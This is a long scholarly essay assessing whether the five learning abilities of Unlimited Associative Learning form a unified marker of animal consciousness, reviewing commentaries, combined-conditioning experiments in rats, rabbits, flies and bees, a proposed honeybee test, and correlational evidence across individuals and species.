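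Montemayor (2021), in *Attention Explains the Transition to Unlimited Associative Learning Better Than Consciousness*, accepts most of the primer's claims about the five abilities but thinks that routines of attention explain all of them. Since attention can operate unconsciously, he concludes that the abilities are not sufficient for consciousness. If he is right, UAL might be a single capacity but a poor marker of consciousness.

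In their 2021 reply, Birch and colleagues argue that attention alone could not enable an animal to tell novel compounds apart, because this is a perceptual ability. That is a good answer to Montemayor, since an animal can attend closely to a pattern and still perceive only its separate features. But it also weakens the cluster claim, because the more the five abilities depend on different kinds of processing, some perceptual and some not, the less reason there is to expect them to be present or absent together.

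### Objections about the hallmarks

Several commentators on the primer questioned whether the eight hallmarks of consciousness, which include binding and global broadcast, form a unity, rather than whether the five learning criteria do. The two questions are connected because Birch and colleagues claim that UAL requires all eight hallmarks working together.

In *Assessing unlimited associative learning as a transition marker*, Irvine (2021) finds that most of the criteria match single hallmarks. Learning about compound stimuli tests for binding, and trace conditioning tests for integration over time. Learning about rewards tests for an evaluative system, and learning about stimuli that combine several senses tests for global broadcast, which she thinks usually includes attention. Novelty matches no particular hallmark and, in her view, partly repeats the idea of open-ended learning. She concludes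 that UAL partly redescribes the list of hallmarks in terms of learning experiments. Ginsburg and Jablonka had criticized other theories for redescribing the conditions of consciousness in much the same way.

For the remaining criteria (intentionality, agency, embodiment and the distinction between self and other), Irvine thinks a better marker would be an animal's ability to represent itself acting in space and to select its actions according to its goals. For example, a harnessed bee that extends its proboscis at an odour doesn't have to choose among actions or work out whether its own movement caused the odour. It could pass tests of compound learning, second-order conditioning and trace conditioning without revealing much about agency. Outcome devaluation with a lever reveals more, because the rat has to know what its action brings. Even so, Irvine doubts that tests of associative learning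 can show how an animal controls a complex body while the information from its senses keeps changing.

Birch and colleagues reply that an animal's model of itself in the world is close to the ability to tell self-caused from other-caused stimuli, which they already count as a requirement of UAL. They also warn against tying consciousness to three-dimensional spatial representation, since an animal that relied on smell and touch might be conscious without such representation. Their reply supports their choice of hallmarks, but it doesn't identify a learning test that would show whether an animal distinguishes self from other.

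Irvine's mapping shows that passing five separate tests establishes a list of hallmarks but gives no evidence that they interact. It doesn't show that the underlying mechanisms are separate. A doctor measures a patient's pulse and breathing separately, although the heart and lungs work together. Irvine doesn't think it would matter much if UAL split into several markers. Researchers could study different sets of hallmarks with the methods best suited to each, and might discover several evolutionary routes to consciousness.

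Brown, LeDoux and Rosenthal write in *The Extra Ingredient* that the eight hallmarks "have almost nothing to do with one another". They think Birch and colleagues collected the hallmarks from various popular theories of consciousness, and that features with such different origins are unlikely to work together or to be jointly sufficient for consciousness. Their commentary does not argue that, for example, compound learning and trace conditioning have unrelated mechanisms.

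They also give examples of the hallmarks occurring unconsciously. The cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement, integrates signals over time without awareness, and nerve endings that detect tissue damage already carry a kind of evaluation. They even count an immune response as a distinction between self and other. This last example is weak, since an immune system that recognizes a virus isn't doing what an animal does when it discounts the effects of its own movements. But the other examples suggest that some hallmarks, in simple forms, can occur without the rest. These examples don't show whether the eight hallmarks would work together in an animal that had them all. The fact that the items on a list came from different theories isn't evidence either way, because each theory might have described a different part of the same system.

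Jablonka and Ginsburg argue in *Living and Experiencing*, a response to later critics, that the hallmarks depend on one another. One critic had proposed that three of them were enough for minimal consciousness: combining features while keeping them distinct, selective attention, and a sense of self. Jablonka and Ginsburg answer that these three already involve the other five. They say a brain has to exchange information between the senses, memory and evaluation to combine the features of a stimulus. This exchange takes time, so the brain needs some working memory to sustain it. Choosing between combined stimuli according to context also requires flexible values.

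The argument is persuasive for stimuli that combine several senses, such as a striped, buzzing object with a particular smell. It is less persuasive for a yellow and violet checkerboard, because a bee might combine the two colours entirely within its visual system. The primer allows a compound stimulus to belong to a single sense, so an animal could meet the compound criterion with much less of the coupled system than Jablonka and Ginsburg describe.

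Godfrey-Smith (2021), in *Learning and the biology of consciousness*, agrees that the hallmarks matter in the evolution of consciousness but thinks that UAL "may have a more limited role". In passages that Birch and colleagues quote, he emphasizes how an active animal responds to events in real time, without learning anything. A fish darting through weeds, for example, has to distinguish the motion it causes by swimming from the motion of an approaching predator. To do this, it must combine information and register its own movements at once, whether or not it remembers the episode.

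In reply, Birch and colleagues accept that animals can use these capacities for purposes other than UAL. They add that an individual animal may develop binding and selective attention before it becomes capable of UAL, which also needs long-term memory. Godfrey-Smith's point is therefore compatible with UAL as a positive marker, but it weakens the idea that UAL unifies the hallmarks. If some hallmarks can develop and be useful before UAL does, evidence of binding or attention in an animal is weak evidence that it also has the learning abilities.

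### A model of how the parts could fit together

Birch and colleagues admit in their reply that the primer did not explain how the hallmarks relate to each other. They point out that Gánti's hallmarks of life also look miscellaneous until one sees the chemoton, his abstract chemical model of a minimal living system. Their equivalent is the "minimal UAL architecture", in which a central association unit exchanges signals with four specialized units that handle sensory information, movement, memory and evaluation. The central unit combines what it receives into a model of the animal and its surroundings, and sends this model back to the other units. There is no separate unit for attention, because Birch and colleagues think each specialized unit amplifies some signals and suppresses others.

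An animal with this architecture could meet all five criteria in one task. Jablonka says in her lecture slides that the memory system must retrieve learned compounds and that the evaluation system must be able to give a value to any compound. Suppose a bee has learned that a mixture of odours means sugar. When it smells the mixture, its memory and evaluation units supply what it has learned, and the central unit makes this available for learning about a different mixture the bee smelled a few seconds earlier. If the sugar later turned bad, the new value could reach the same central unit and change the bee's response to both mixtures.

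The model addresses Brown and colleagues' suggestion that the hallmarks are too unrelated to work together, since it describes a way they could. But it is not evidence that they do in bees or any other particular animal. An animal could show all the hallmarks through separate mechanisms, so finding them together wouldn't show that they share one. To find out, researchers would have to trace the mechanism behind each hallmark, or disable the proposed shared mechanism and see whether the hallmarks disappear together.

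Even success in a task that combined all five criteria would not establish this architecture. Birch and colleagues acknowledge that systems in which signals travel in only one direction could, in theory, produce UAL. They see no reason to think such systems could realistically have evolved, but that is a further assumption. The anatomy may also differ from the model. Jablonka and Ginsburg report that in fish, a system for remembering events, in the fish counterpart of the hippocampus, seems to act as the global workspace. They say this may require changes to the original model, which places memory in one of the specialized units and the workspace at the centre.

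### How much a combined test would add

A combined test is a single task that an animal can solve only by using two or more of the abilities in the criteria together. A hypothetical example can show why such a test might be much more informative than separate tests. Suppose there are 1,000 animal species. In half of them, one shared system produces all the learning abilities, and in the other half, separate mechanisms do. If a researcher picks a species at random, the odds that it has a shared system are even.

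Suppose 500 species have a shared system and another 500 have separate mechanisms. If the probability of passing all five separate tests is 0.6 for a species in the first group and 0.4 for one in the second, then 300 of the first group and 200 of the second will pass. Passing therefore multiplies the odds of a shared system by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and raises its probability from 0.50 to 300 out of 500, or 0.60. Birch was right that separate successes raise the probability of the whole package, but on these numbers the increase is small.

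The researcher now gives a combined test to the species that passed. Suppose a species passes this test with probability 0.5 if it has a shared system and 0.05 if it has separate mechanisms. Of the 300 species with a shared system, 150 will pass, compared with 10 of the other 200. For a species that passes, the odds of a shared system rise by a further factor of 10, to 15 to 1, or a probability of about 0.94. Failure would be much less informative. The species that fail would include 150 with a shared system and 190 without, so the probability would fall only from 0.60 to about 0.44.

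These results depend heavily on the assumptions. The table shows what happens when one of them changes and the others stay the same.

| Assumption | Probability of a shared system after five separate passes | After a combined pass as well |
|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| Only 1 species in 10 has a shared system | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Separate mechanisms produce five passes with probability 0.03, not 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.995 |
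| Separate mechanisms produce a combined pass with probability 0.4, not 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

Theoretical arguments could affect the starting odds. Someone who finds the working-memory argument convincing might start above even odds, while someone who agrees with Brown and colleagues might start well below them.

The figure of 0.03 is roughly the probability of passing all five tests without a shared system if separate mechanisms evolved independently and each had an even chance of being present (0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03). But the argument about changing environments implies that if the abilities are of little use without one another, evolution should tend to bring them together even when their mechanisms are separate. The stronger this ecological argument is, the closer the figure should be to 0.4 or higher, and the less evidence five separate passes provide for a shared mechanism.

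The most important assumption is that separate mechanisms rarely succeed in a combined test. This holds if they cannot exchange information, as in the hypothetical bee that learns patterns by sight and second-order associations by smell. But separate mechanisms might be linked in series. One could recognize an odour mixture, a second could keep the result active for a few seconds, and a third could attach a value to it. Such an animal might do well in a combined test even if it had no central association unit and signals travelled in only one direction. If such links are common, 0.05 is far too low a probability that separate mechanisms would pass. If the probability is 0.4 instead, a combined pass raises the probability of a shared system only from 0.60 to 0.65.

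The combined test would still show whether the animal can use the abilities together, which separate tests leave open. Ginsburg and Jablonka define UAL by what an animal can learn, so an animal whose separate mechanisms were linked in series could have UAL in the full sense. Finding out whether it also had the two-way connections that Birch and colleagues consider sufficient for consciousness would require some evidence from its brain.

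## Experiments that combine several criteria in one task

Psychologists combined some of the criteria in single experiments long before the 2020 primer, though they were studying memory, not consciousness. In *Temporal encoding in trace conditioning*, Cole, Barnet and Miller (1995) trained rats to associate a tone with a shock across an empty interval, then used that tone for second-order conditioning. Over twelve days, 48 thirsty rats heard a five-second tone 48 times, each time followed by a brief shock to the feet. For half the rats the shock came as soon as the tone stopped, and for the other half it came five seconds later.

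Cole and colleagues then tested half of each group for fear of the tone. The remaining rats heard the tone four more times without shock, followed immediately each time by five seconds of clicks. Because a frightened rat stops drinking, they measured fear by how long a rat took to complete five seconds of licking at a water tube while a sound played.

The rats trained with a gap were less afraid of the tone, which is the usual effect of a gap. But they were more afraid of the clicks, even though they could only have learned to fear the clicks through the tone. Cole and colleagues explain this by timing. A rat that had learned to expect a shock five seconds after the tone would expect it just as the clicks ended, so the clicks would signal that it was coming. If the rat had instead learned to expect the shock at the end of the tone, it would expect it as the clicks began, too late for the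 clicks to be a signal. This would also explain an earlier finding, noted by Barnet, Cole and Miller (1997), that animals usually learn little about a new stimulus that comes after the familiar one.

A strongly feared tone might instead have distracted the rats from the clicks, or the rats might have learned that clicks after such a tone meant safety. In a second experiment, 24 rats heard the tone and clicks in sequence before either sound meant anything, and the tone came with shocks only afterward. The result was the same, which counts against both explanations.

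Neither experiment had a group that heard the tone and the clicks at unrelated times. This matters less than usual, because if the rats had merely confused the clicks with the tone, those most afraid of the tone should also have been most afraid of the clicks. But without that group, it is unclear whether the rats trained with no gap learned anything about the clicks.

Honey and Dwyer (2021), in *Higher-Order Conditioning*, describe further experiments in which a gap strengthened second-order learning, and they explain the effect without assuming that rats remember the timing. On their account, a rat that gets a shock some seconds after a tone links the shock to a faded memory of the tone. When a second sound later reminds the rat of the tone, that memory is also faint, and the match between the two faint memories produces the fear. *Temporal map formation in appetitive second-order conditioning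 in rats* reports three experiments with rewards. The results mostly fit the timing account, but the rats showed no sign of anticipating when the reward was due. On either explanation, the gap in the first phase changes what the animal learns in the second, which separate tests of trace and second-order conditioning could not have revealed.

Cole and colleagues' results contradict Birch and colleagues' statement that, as far as they knew, experimenters had always studied the elements separately. Cole and colleagues also cite an even earlier study, from 1981, in which Kehoe, Feyer and Moses varied the interval before the outcome in rabbits and measured second-order conditioning. The tone and the clicks were single stimuli, so the results don't contradict the primer's more specific claim that nobody had directly tested second-order trace conditioning with compound stimuli.

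Experimenters have also put the gap between the two signals. Coureaud, Colombel and colleagues (2022) report in *Higher-order trace conditioning in newborn rabbits* that pups linked one odour with another across 10 seconds in sensory preconditioning and 30 seconds in second-order conditioning. These are long gaps for such young animals, though lingering odour is as much of a concern here as in bees.

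### Adding compound stimuli

*Novel sensory preconditioning procedures identify a specific role for the hippocampus* (Lin, Dumigan and colleagues, 2016) came closer to combining all the criteria in one task. Half of the 32 rats had damage to the hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory, and the other half had sham surgery that left it intact. For six days the rats experienced two combinations, such as a light on the left with a tone and a light on the right with clicks. The tone was then played without its light, and a shock followed after an empty interval of 40 seconds. No shock followed the clicks.

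In the first experiment, the eight intact rats moved about less, a sign of fear, when the tone came with its original light than when the same tone came with the other light. In a second experiment, another eight intact rats were no more afraid of the original light than of the other when each light came alone, so the first group was probably not adding a fear of the light to a fear of the tone. Lin and colleagues conclude that the tone had reminded the rats of the whole combination during training, and that the rats had linked that combination with the shock.

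This conclusion depends partly on finding no difference among eight rats, which is weak evidence. But the rats with hippocampal damage did fear the original light more than the other one, so the test could detect such a fear.

The design combines compound stimuli, a long gap and sensory preconditioning, and it predates the primer by four years. The primer's specific claim is still correct if second-order conditioning includes only the version in which the first stimulus already has a value. Lin and colleagues also didn't use the strict test of compound learning, in which the whole has a different value from its parts.

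An experiment can use compound stimuli without testing whether the animal learns them as wholes. Brembs and Heisenberg (2001), in *Conditioning with compound stimuli in Drosophila melanogaster in the flight simulator*, presented colours and patterns together to tethered fruit flies. They found solid sensory preconditioning and a small second-order conditioning effect, which was statistically significant only when they pooled two experiments. The flies had therefore linked colours with patterns, but they could have done this while storing the two separately.

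| Study | Animals | Criteria joined | Criteria left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cole and colleagues | Rats | Second-order and trace conditioning | Compound stimuli, revaluation |
| Coureaud and colleagues | Newborn rabbits | Second-order and trace conditioning | Compound stimuli, revaluation |
| Lin and colleagues | Rats | Compound stimuli and trace conditioning, with sensory preconditioning | Second-order conditioning in the strict sense, revaluation |
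| Brembs and Heisenberg | Fruit flies | Second-order conditioning, with colours and patterns shown together | Compounds learned as wholes, trace conditioning, revaluation |

The table leaves out novelty, which is easier to arrange in laboratory animals than in foraging bees. Cole and colleagues' rats, for example, had never taken part in an experiment. None of the four studies tested revaluation.

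### A full test for a honeybee

A full test would have to include revaluation and follow the same animal throughout. It could use harnessed honeybees, eight odours labelled A to H, and the proboscis response. Raising the bees indoors, away from flowers, would ensure that the odours were new to them.

In the first phase, the bee smells four mixtures, each for half a second. Sugar follows AB and CD after 4.5 seconds of clean air, and nothing follows AC and BD. This is the four-stimulus test of compound learning, which a bee cannot pass by adding up the values of the separate odours.

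In the second phase, the bee gets no sugar and smells four new mixtures, each followed by an old one. EF comes before AB, GH before CD, EG before AC, and FH before BD. Each new odour comes before a good mixture half the time, so the separate odours are again uninformative. A second or two of clean air has to separate the new mixture from the old one. Otherwise EF might linger and blend with AB, and a bee that learns mixtures as wholes might not recognize AB in a blend of four odours.

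The third phase changes the value of the sugar. The experimenter feeds the bee the same sugar solution with no odours present and makes the bee ill soon afterwards. Letting the bee drink until it was full would be easier, but a full bee may ignore every odour, including those it has never connected with sugar. A pilot experiment would first have to show that the illness makes bees refuse that solution.

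In the final phase, the bee smells the new mixtures and then the old ones, without sugar. If it has all the abilities being tested and the sugar has kept its value, it should respond more to EF and GH than to EG and FH. If the sugar has made it ill, that preference should already be absent at the first presentation. Each phase also needs controls.

| Phase | Control group | Rival explanation | What the rival explanation predicts |
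|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Old mixtures, gap, sugar | Same mixtures and sugar at unrelated times | Sugar makes bees excitable | Controls respond as much as trained bees |
| 1. Old mixtures, gap, sugar | Six seconds of odour before the same gap | Bees smell leftover odour when the sugar arrives | Controls learn better than trained bees |
| 2. New mixtures before old ones | New and old mixtures at unrelated times | EF happens to smell like AB | Controls also prefer EF to EG |
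| 2. New mixtures before old ones | Same pairs, for bees that had sugar at unrelated times in phase 1 | Bees come to prefer EF whether or not AB has meant sugar | Controls also prefer EF to EG |
| 3. Sugar, then illness | Same sugar and illness many hours apart | Illness makes bees sluggish | Both groups respond less, and by the same amount |
| 4. Test without sugar | No illness in phase 3 | Bees lose interest during the test because no sugar comes | Both groups start equally high and decline together |

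The experimenter should also finish by touching each bee's antennae with a different food. A bee that still doesn't extend its proboscis may be too weak or too full to respond to anything, so its lack of response during the test means little.

It would be especially awkward if the bees that had been ill stopped responding to AB but continued to respond to EF. They would have shown second-order conditioning and revaluation, but the new value of the sugar would not have carried over to the second mixture. Honey and Dwyer's review suggests that this could well happen. In several second-order experiments, researchers presented the first stimulus alone until animals stopped responding to it, but the animals still responded to the second. They may have linked the second stimulus directly to the outcome or to the response.

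*Sensory preconditioning in newborn rabbits* describes a similar result. After second-order conditioning, researchers disrupted the pups' memory of the first odour, and the pups still responded to the second. The paper also notes that in sensory preconditioning, adult mammals stopped responding to the second stimulus once they had unlearned the first. The bee's response to EF might therefore be more sensitive to the sugar's value if the bee first learns that EF comes before AB and then that AB means sugar.

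That version would no longer test second-order conditioning as the primer defines it, and Honey and Dwyer cite sensory preconditioning experiments in which the response to the second stimulus persisted anyway. Unlearning a signal is also different from learning that the reward has turned bad. The best solution would be to train a separate group of bees in each order. If the new value carried over in only one order, that would show that the bees could combine the abilities but that the result depended on how they had learned the links.

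### Why failure would show little

The bee must learn the old mixtures across the gap, then transfer their value to the new ones, then learn that the sugar is now bad, and finally use all of this in the test. If each step succeeds 80% of the time and the steps are independent, a bee completes all four about 41% of the time (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). Of 50 bees that all have the capacity, about 30 would fail.

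The steps may well not be independent. If the same fifth of the bees failed at every step, because they were tired or old, 80% would complete the sequence, but if a different fifth failed at each step, only 20% would. The experimenter cannot tell from the final score alone which of these happened, or whether the bees lack the capacity.

Detecting weak effects also requires many bees. An experimenter would need about 80 bees in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as Hussaini and colleagues' 40% against 20%, at the usual 5% significance level. If the added steps reduced the difference to 30% against 20%, they would need about 290 per group. A null result from 40 bees per group would therefore be weak evidence against UAL.

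Testing some bees after each phase would help to locate a failure. If those bees had failed to learn AB, the final result would not be evidence about second-order conditioning. The tested bees should not continue to the next phase, because an unrewarded test teaches them that the mixtures no longer bring sugar. Cole and colleagues used a similar check when they tested the tone on rats that had not yet heard the clicks.

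### What success would leave open

Birch complained that nobody had looked for second-order conditioning with novel compounds in bees. A clear success would answer that complaint, but only for smell. A bee that could do all this with odours alone would meet the definition of UAL, but the case for its consciousness would still be incomplete, because a capacity confined to smell might not need global broadcast.

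The experimenter could replace EF, GH, EG and FH with combinations of colours and keep the old odour mixtures. A bee that succeeded would have transferred a value from smell to sight, which a bee whose learning systems were isolated from each other could not do. Failure would again be ambiguous, because harnessed bees may be unable to learn combinations of colours at all.

The test also leaves out much of what "unlimited" implies. It has only two links, from EF to AB and from AB to sugar, whereas the primer describes long chains that include actions. The bee never chooses an action, because its only response is to extend its proboscis. To test actions, an experimenter could let free-flying bees learn that a turn in a maze leads to one pattern, which leads to another. But timing would be harder to control, and all other cues would be difficult to keep out of the maze.

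### Errors and limits as evidence

The philosopher of science Marta Halina (2022) argues in *Unlimited Associative Learning as a Null Hypothesis* that pass-or-fail tests reveal little about how an animal solves a problem. She focuses on causal reasoning, and one of her examples is an experiment by Amanda Seed and colleagues in which eight rooks had to get food out of a tube without letting it drop into a trap. Seven learned to do it and also succeeded with a second tube. Only one, Guillem, went on to solve two further tubes that had no useful visual cue in common. Seed and colleagues suggested tentatively that Guillem might have understood the causes involved.

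Halina thinks UAL could explain Guillem's success equally well. A rook that has handled objects all its life has had many chances to learn that solid things don't pass through each other and that unsupported things fall. She argues against designing a harder test to exclude UAL, because causal reasoning and UAL are only two of many possible explanations, and ruling out one doesn't establish the other. She recommends comparing a wider range of hypotheses about how animals process information, and studying their errors, biases and limits as well as their successes. She calls this signature testing, following the comparative psychologist Alex Taylor and colleagues.

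Lin and colleagues' rats show why this could matter for UAL. Only the rats with hippocampal damage would have passed a test that required fear of the original light alone, and only the healthy rats would have passed one that required fear of the light and tone together. Only the pattern across both tests suggests that the two groups were using different kinds of memory.

An experimenter could look for similar patterns in bees. If bees respond to EG nearly as much as to EF, they are probably relying partly on the odour the two share. If a gap before the sugar weakens their response to AB but strengthens their response to EF, they resemble rats in a way that a pass-or-fail result would not show. The experimenter could also vary the gap's length. If the same short-term memory serves both simple trace conditioning and the combined task, bees should begin to fail at about the same gap length in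 both.

Halina expects animals with the same mechanisms to show similar patterns, but different mechanisms can also produce similar patterns. Bees would do worse as the gap grew longer whether they relied on working memory or a fading chemical trace. A puff of an irrelevant odour during the gap might show which they use. It should disrupt a working memory that can hold only one or two items, but have less effect on a chemical trace in cells that the irrelevant odour doesn't excite.

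## Correlations among the criteria and the effects of brain damage

A combined test cannot show whether the five abilities share a mechanism. Birch and colleagues claim that the mechanisms overlap, and so predict that the abilities should develop together as an animal grows up, occur together across species, and be impaired together by brain injury.

Birch and colleagues expect only that the development of the abilities will be at least partly linked, that finding one in a species will make the others more likely, and that an injury affecting one will have some effect on the rest. They add that the correlation across species "need not be perfect", since an ability may sometimes evolve alone.

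The predictions are worded so loosely that they are hard to refute. Adults learn most things better than newborns, and healthy animals learn better than sick ones, so almost any two abilities will show some positive correlation. A stricter version needs a comparison, most obviously with simple learning such as delay conditioning, which Birch and colleagues say may survive when an injury impairs the five abilities. If those abilities form a cluster, trace conditioning should correlate more strongly with second-order conditioning than either does with delay conditioning.

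### Development

The developmental prediction would fail if the abilities appeared at unrelated ages and progress in one didn't help the others develop. The evidence from young rats is only a partial test of this. Experimenters trained hooded rats between 15 and 30 days old to fear a tone or a light. The pups could learn about an immediate shock at a younger age than a shock that came after a gap, and older pups could bridge longer gaps. This shows that trace conditioning develops later than delay conditioning. It doesn't show whether trace conditioning develops alongside the other criteria, because delay conditioning isn't one of them.

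The ages also depend on the sense involved. Rat pups are slow to learn to blink at a tone, partly because their hearing is immature. When experimenters stimulated the hearing pathway in the brain instead of playing a tone, pups showed moderate delay conditioning at 12 days. In Coureaud and colleagues' experiment, newborn rabbits managed second-order conditioning with odours across 30 seconds. Comparisons of ages therefore have to stay within one sense. Otherwise, second-order conditioning with odours might seem to develop long before trace conditioning with lights only because smell matures before sight.

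The age at which compound learning appears is hard to determine for another reason. When two stimuli are presented together, adult rats often learn mainly about the more noticeable one, whereas suckling pups tend to learn about both. A change in a pup's score on a compound test might therefore reflect a change in what the pup notices rather than a new ability to learn the compound as a whole.

Goldsberry, Kim and Freeman (2015), in *Developmental Changes in Hippocampal Associative Coding*, recorded from cells in the hippocampus while rat pups went through trace eyeblink conditioning, to find out why learning that depends on the hippocampus emerges later than simple associative learning. If trace and compound learning both require a mature enough hippocampus, they should appear at about the same age. But other parts of a young rat's brain are maturing too, so appearing at the same age would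 be weak evidence that they share a mechanism.

Changing one ability and watching the others would be more informative. In *CS-US Preexposure Effects on Trace Eyeblink Conditioning in Young Rats* (2006), rats aged 20 or 24 days received a signal paired with something that made them blink, the same two stimuli at unrelated times, or neither. Four days later, experimenters trained them with or without a gap between the two stimuli. The early pairings sped up learning without the gap (delay conditioning) but not with it (trace conditioning).

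The same design could test Birch and colleagues' prediction if second-order training replaced the early pairings. If the abilities enable one another, pups given that training should learn across a gap sooner than pups given the same stimuli at unrelated times.

### Comparisons between species

Birch and colleagues state the prediction about species in two ways. In their main discussion, finding one ability in a species raises the probability of finding the others. In their summary, it raises the probability that the species has all of them. The summary version is true even of unrelated abilities, because a species that has all of them must have each one. If five unrelated abilities, including trace conditioning, each occurred in half of all species, one species in 32 would have all five by chance. Among species with trace conditioning, the proportion would be one in 16, because only the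 other four would be left to chance.

Only the first version is a real test, because it would fail if species with trace conditioning were no more likely than other species to have second-order conditioning.

Testing for a correlation among the criteria is complicated because related species are not independent data points. Suppose a researcher tests ten species of bee and ten species of slug, and all the bees pass tests of trace and second-order conditioning while all the slugs fail both. The correlation is perfect across the 20 species, but the bees may all have inherited both abilities from one ancestor, in which case they shouldn't be counted as ten separate cases of the abilities occurring together.

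The evidence for a correlation depends on how often the abilities have appeared or disappeared together on separate branches of the family tree. Birch and colleagues themselves conjecture that UAL arose only three times, in vertebrates, arthropods and the group that includes octopuses, squid and cuttlefish. Three joint appearances would be weak evidence of a correlation even if all three were certain. Later losses could supply more cases, especially if a species had lost one ability and a close relative had kept it.

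The test also requires species that differ in these abilities. Colombo and Scarf (2020), in *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?*, argue that non-human vertebrates differ in degree but not in the kinds of cognitive ability they have. If they are right, and nearly every vertebrate has all five abilities, a list of which vertebrates have which abilities cannot reveal a correlation. Researchers would have to measure how well each species performs, or study invertebrates.

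*Rapid expansion and visual specialisation of learning and memory centres* describes a comparison of the second kind, between related butterflies. *Heliconius erato* has larger mushroom bodies than *Dryas iulia*. Insects use these structures for much of their learning and memory. Both species learned that two colours brought food only when they appeared together, but *Heliconius* was more accurate after training. However, a butterfly could solve this task by adding up the values of the colours, so the greater accuracy may not reflect a better ability to learn wholes. The comparison would have to include trace and second-order conditioning, and many more pairs of species, to provide evidence about the cluster.

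### Individual honeybees

The primer makes no prediction about differences within a species, but overlapping mechanisms could cause those differences to be correlated. If bees vary in some mechanism that serves both compound learning and revaluation, those that do well at one should tend to do well at the other.

Finke, Scheiner and colleagues (2023), in *Individual consistency in the learning abilities of honey bees*, gave the same bees a reversal task and a patterning task like the checkerboard experiment, in which two stimuli brought sugar separately but not together. They ran the experiment four times, with free-flying and harnessed bees and with colours and odours. Kuklovsky, Avarguès-Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Visual learning performance in free-flying honey bees is independent of sucrose*, later repeated the version with free-flying bees and colours.

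In the table, a correlation of 1 means that the two tests ranked the bees in the same order, and 0 means that the rankings were unrelated. "Simple learning" is the first phase of the reversal task, before the stimuli swapped roles. Correlations with reversal include only bees that had passed that phase, because a bee must learn the original rule before it can learn the reversed one.

| Experiment | Bees in the reversal–patterning comparison | Reversal and patterning | Simple learning and reversal | Simple learning and patterning |
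|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finke and colleagues, free-flying, colours | 27 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Finke and colleagues, free-flying, odours | 20 | 0.19 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Finke and colleagues, harnessed, colours | 61 | 0.18 | – | 0.18 |
| Finke and colleagues, harnessed, odours | 42 | 0.15 | – | 0.33 |
| Kuklovsky and colleagues, free-flying, colours | 26 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

None of the correlations between reversal and patterning was statistically significant. Kuklovsky and colleagues conclude that distinct mental modules support the two abilities. Finke and colleagues are inclined to agree, though they acknowledge that small samples could have hidden a weak general factor.

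The data fit a weak relationship better than none. All five correlations are positive, which would happen about once in 32 times if the true correlation were zero. Their average, weighted by the number of bees, is about 0.21, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.05 to 0.35. Among the harnessed bees in the odour experiment, 55% of those that managed the reversal also passed the patterning test, compared with 40% of those that failed it.

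But the stricter prediction is poorly supported. In all three experiments with free-flying bees, reversal and patterning each correlated more strongly with simple learning than with each other. If they were related only because both depend on simple learning, the correlation between them should be about the product of the other two. The products are 0.22, 0.28 and 0.38, and the observed correlations were 0.25, 0.19 and 0.33. A bee that is good at linking colours with sugar has an advantage in both tasks, which is enough to explain the correlation between them.

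The samples are too small to rule out such a link, and reversal is a weak test of revaluation. Neither team tested the bees on trace or second-order conditioning, so the results cover only one of the ten pairs of criteria.

Finke and colleagues also describe signs that bees specialize. In their earlier work, bees that did well on simple colour tasks also did well on a harder visual task, but skill with colours did not predict skill with odours. They cite other researchers who found a trade-off, related to the bees' genes, between learning about rewards and learning about punishments. A bee's success in learning with sugar might therefore poorly predict how well it learns with shocks, although the UAL criteria do not distinguish between the two.

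### Unreliable tests

A weak correlation may also be due to poor measurement. The reliability of a test is the extent to which it gives the same animals the same relative scores when they take it again, on a scale from 0 to 1. Random variation in either test weakens the correlation between them:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

If the true correlation between trace and second-order conditioning is 0.6 and each test has a reliability of 0.4, the observed correlation will be about 0.6 × √(0.4 × 0.4), or 0.24. An experimenter would need about 134 animals to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% level, compared with about 20 if both tests were perfectly reliable.

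Low reliability is common. *The repeatability of cognitive performance* (Cauchoix, Chow and colleagues, 2018) combined 44 studies of 25 species and found average repeatabilities between 0.15 and 0.28. If two tests each had a reliability of 0.2, a true correlation of 0.6 between them would shrink to 0.12, and the experimenter would need more than 500 animals to detect it. Tests of people can have the same problem. *The reliability of the serial reaction time task* (Oliveira, Hayiou-Thomas and Henderson, 2023) combined data from 719 people on a task in which they respond faster as they pick up a repeating sequence. The effect is robust in groups, but its reliability on retesting was below 0.40.

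For example, a free-flying bee that would choose correctly 70% of the time in the long run would score below 60% or above 80% in more than one in five tests of 20 choices, through luck alone. Luck affects the scores of harnessed bees even more, because they met each stimulus only once in the final test.

If reversal and patterning were related strongly enough to produce an observed correlation of 0.24, the chance of a significant result would have ranged from about 17% in the experiment with 20 bees to 46% in the one with 61. Each experiment was therefore more likely than not to give a nonsignificant result. An observed average of 0.21 would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.5 if both tests had a reliability of 0.4, but only about 0.26 if both had a reliability of 0.8. The experimenters would have to give each test twice to find out which reliability is closer to the real one.

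Unreliability is a less convincing explanation for the stronger correlations with simple learning. The three scores came from similar tests, so luck should have weakened all three correlations by similar amounts.

### Common factors and common mechanisms

With more than two tests, researchers often look for a common factor, a single number for each animal that accounts for as much of the variation in the test scores as possible. *The causes of variation in learning and behavior* describes an experiment in which 56 mice took five learning tests, including fear conditioning, telling odours apart and finding their way. Mice that did well on one test tended to do well on the others, and one factor explained 38% of the variation in their scores.

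The 38% is less than it sounds, because five unrelated tests would each contribute 20% of the variation. A single factor could therefore reach 20% without any general ability, and somewhat more by chance in a small sample. If every pair of tests were equally related, 38% would correspond to a correlation of about 0.22, close to the average for reversal and patterning in bees. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* reports that later experiments on mice gave similar figures, and that most birds tested also show a common factor, although the results for song sparrows required two.

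Scores on different criteria can share a common factor without depending on a common mechanism. Hunger, age or illness, for example, could affect an animal's scores on all of them. Kuklovsky and colleagues checked one such cause by measuring the weakest sugar solution that would make each bee extend its proboscis. They found no significant correlation between this measure and success in any of the tasks. However, most of the bees responded to nearly every solution, so the measure varied little between bees and a correlation would have been hard to detect.

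*General cognitive performance declines with female age* raises the possibility that a common factor could arise because all the tests depend on ordinary associative learning. This is particularly relevant to UAL because every UAL criterion depends on associative learning by definition. A mouse that is slow to link anything with a reward will do badly on all five criteria, even if the extra mechanisms for compounds, gaps and revaluation have nothing in common.

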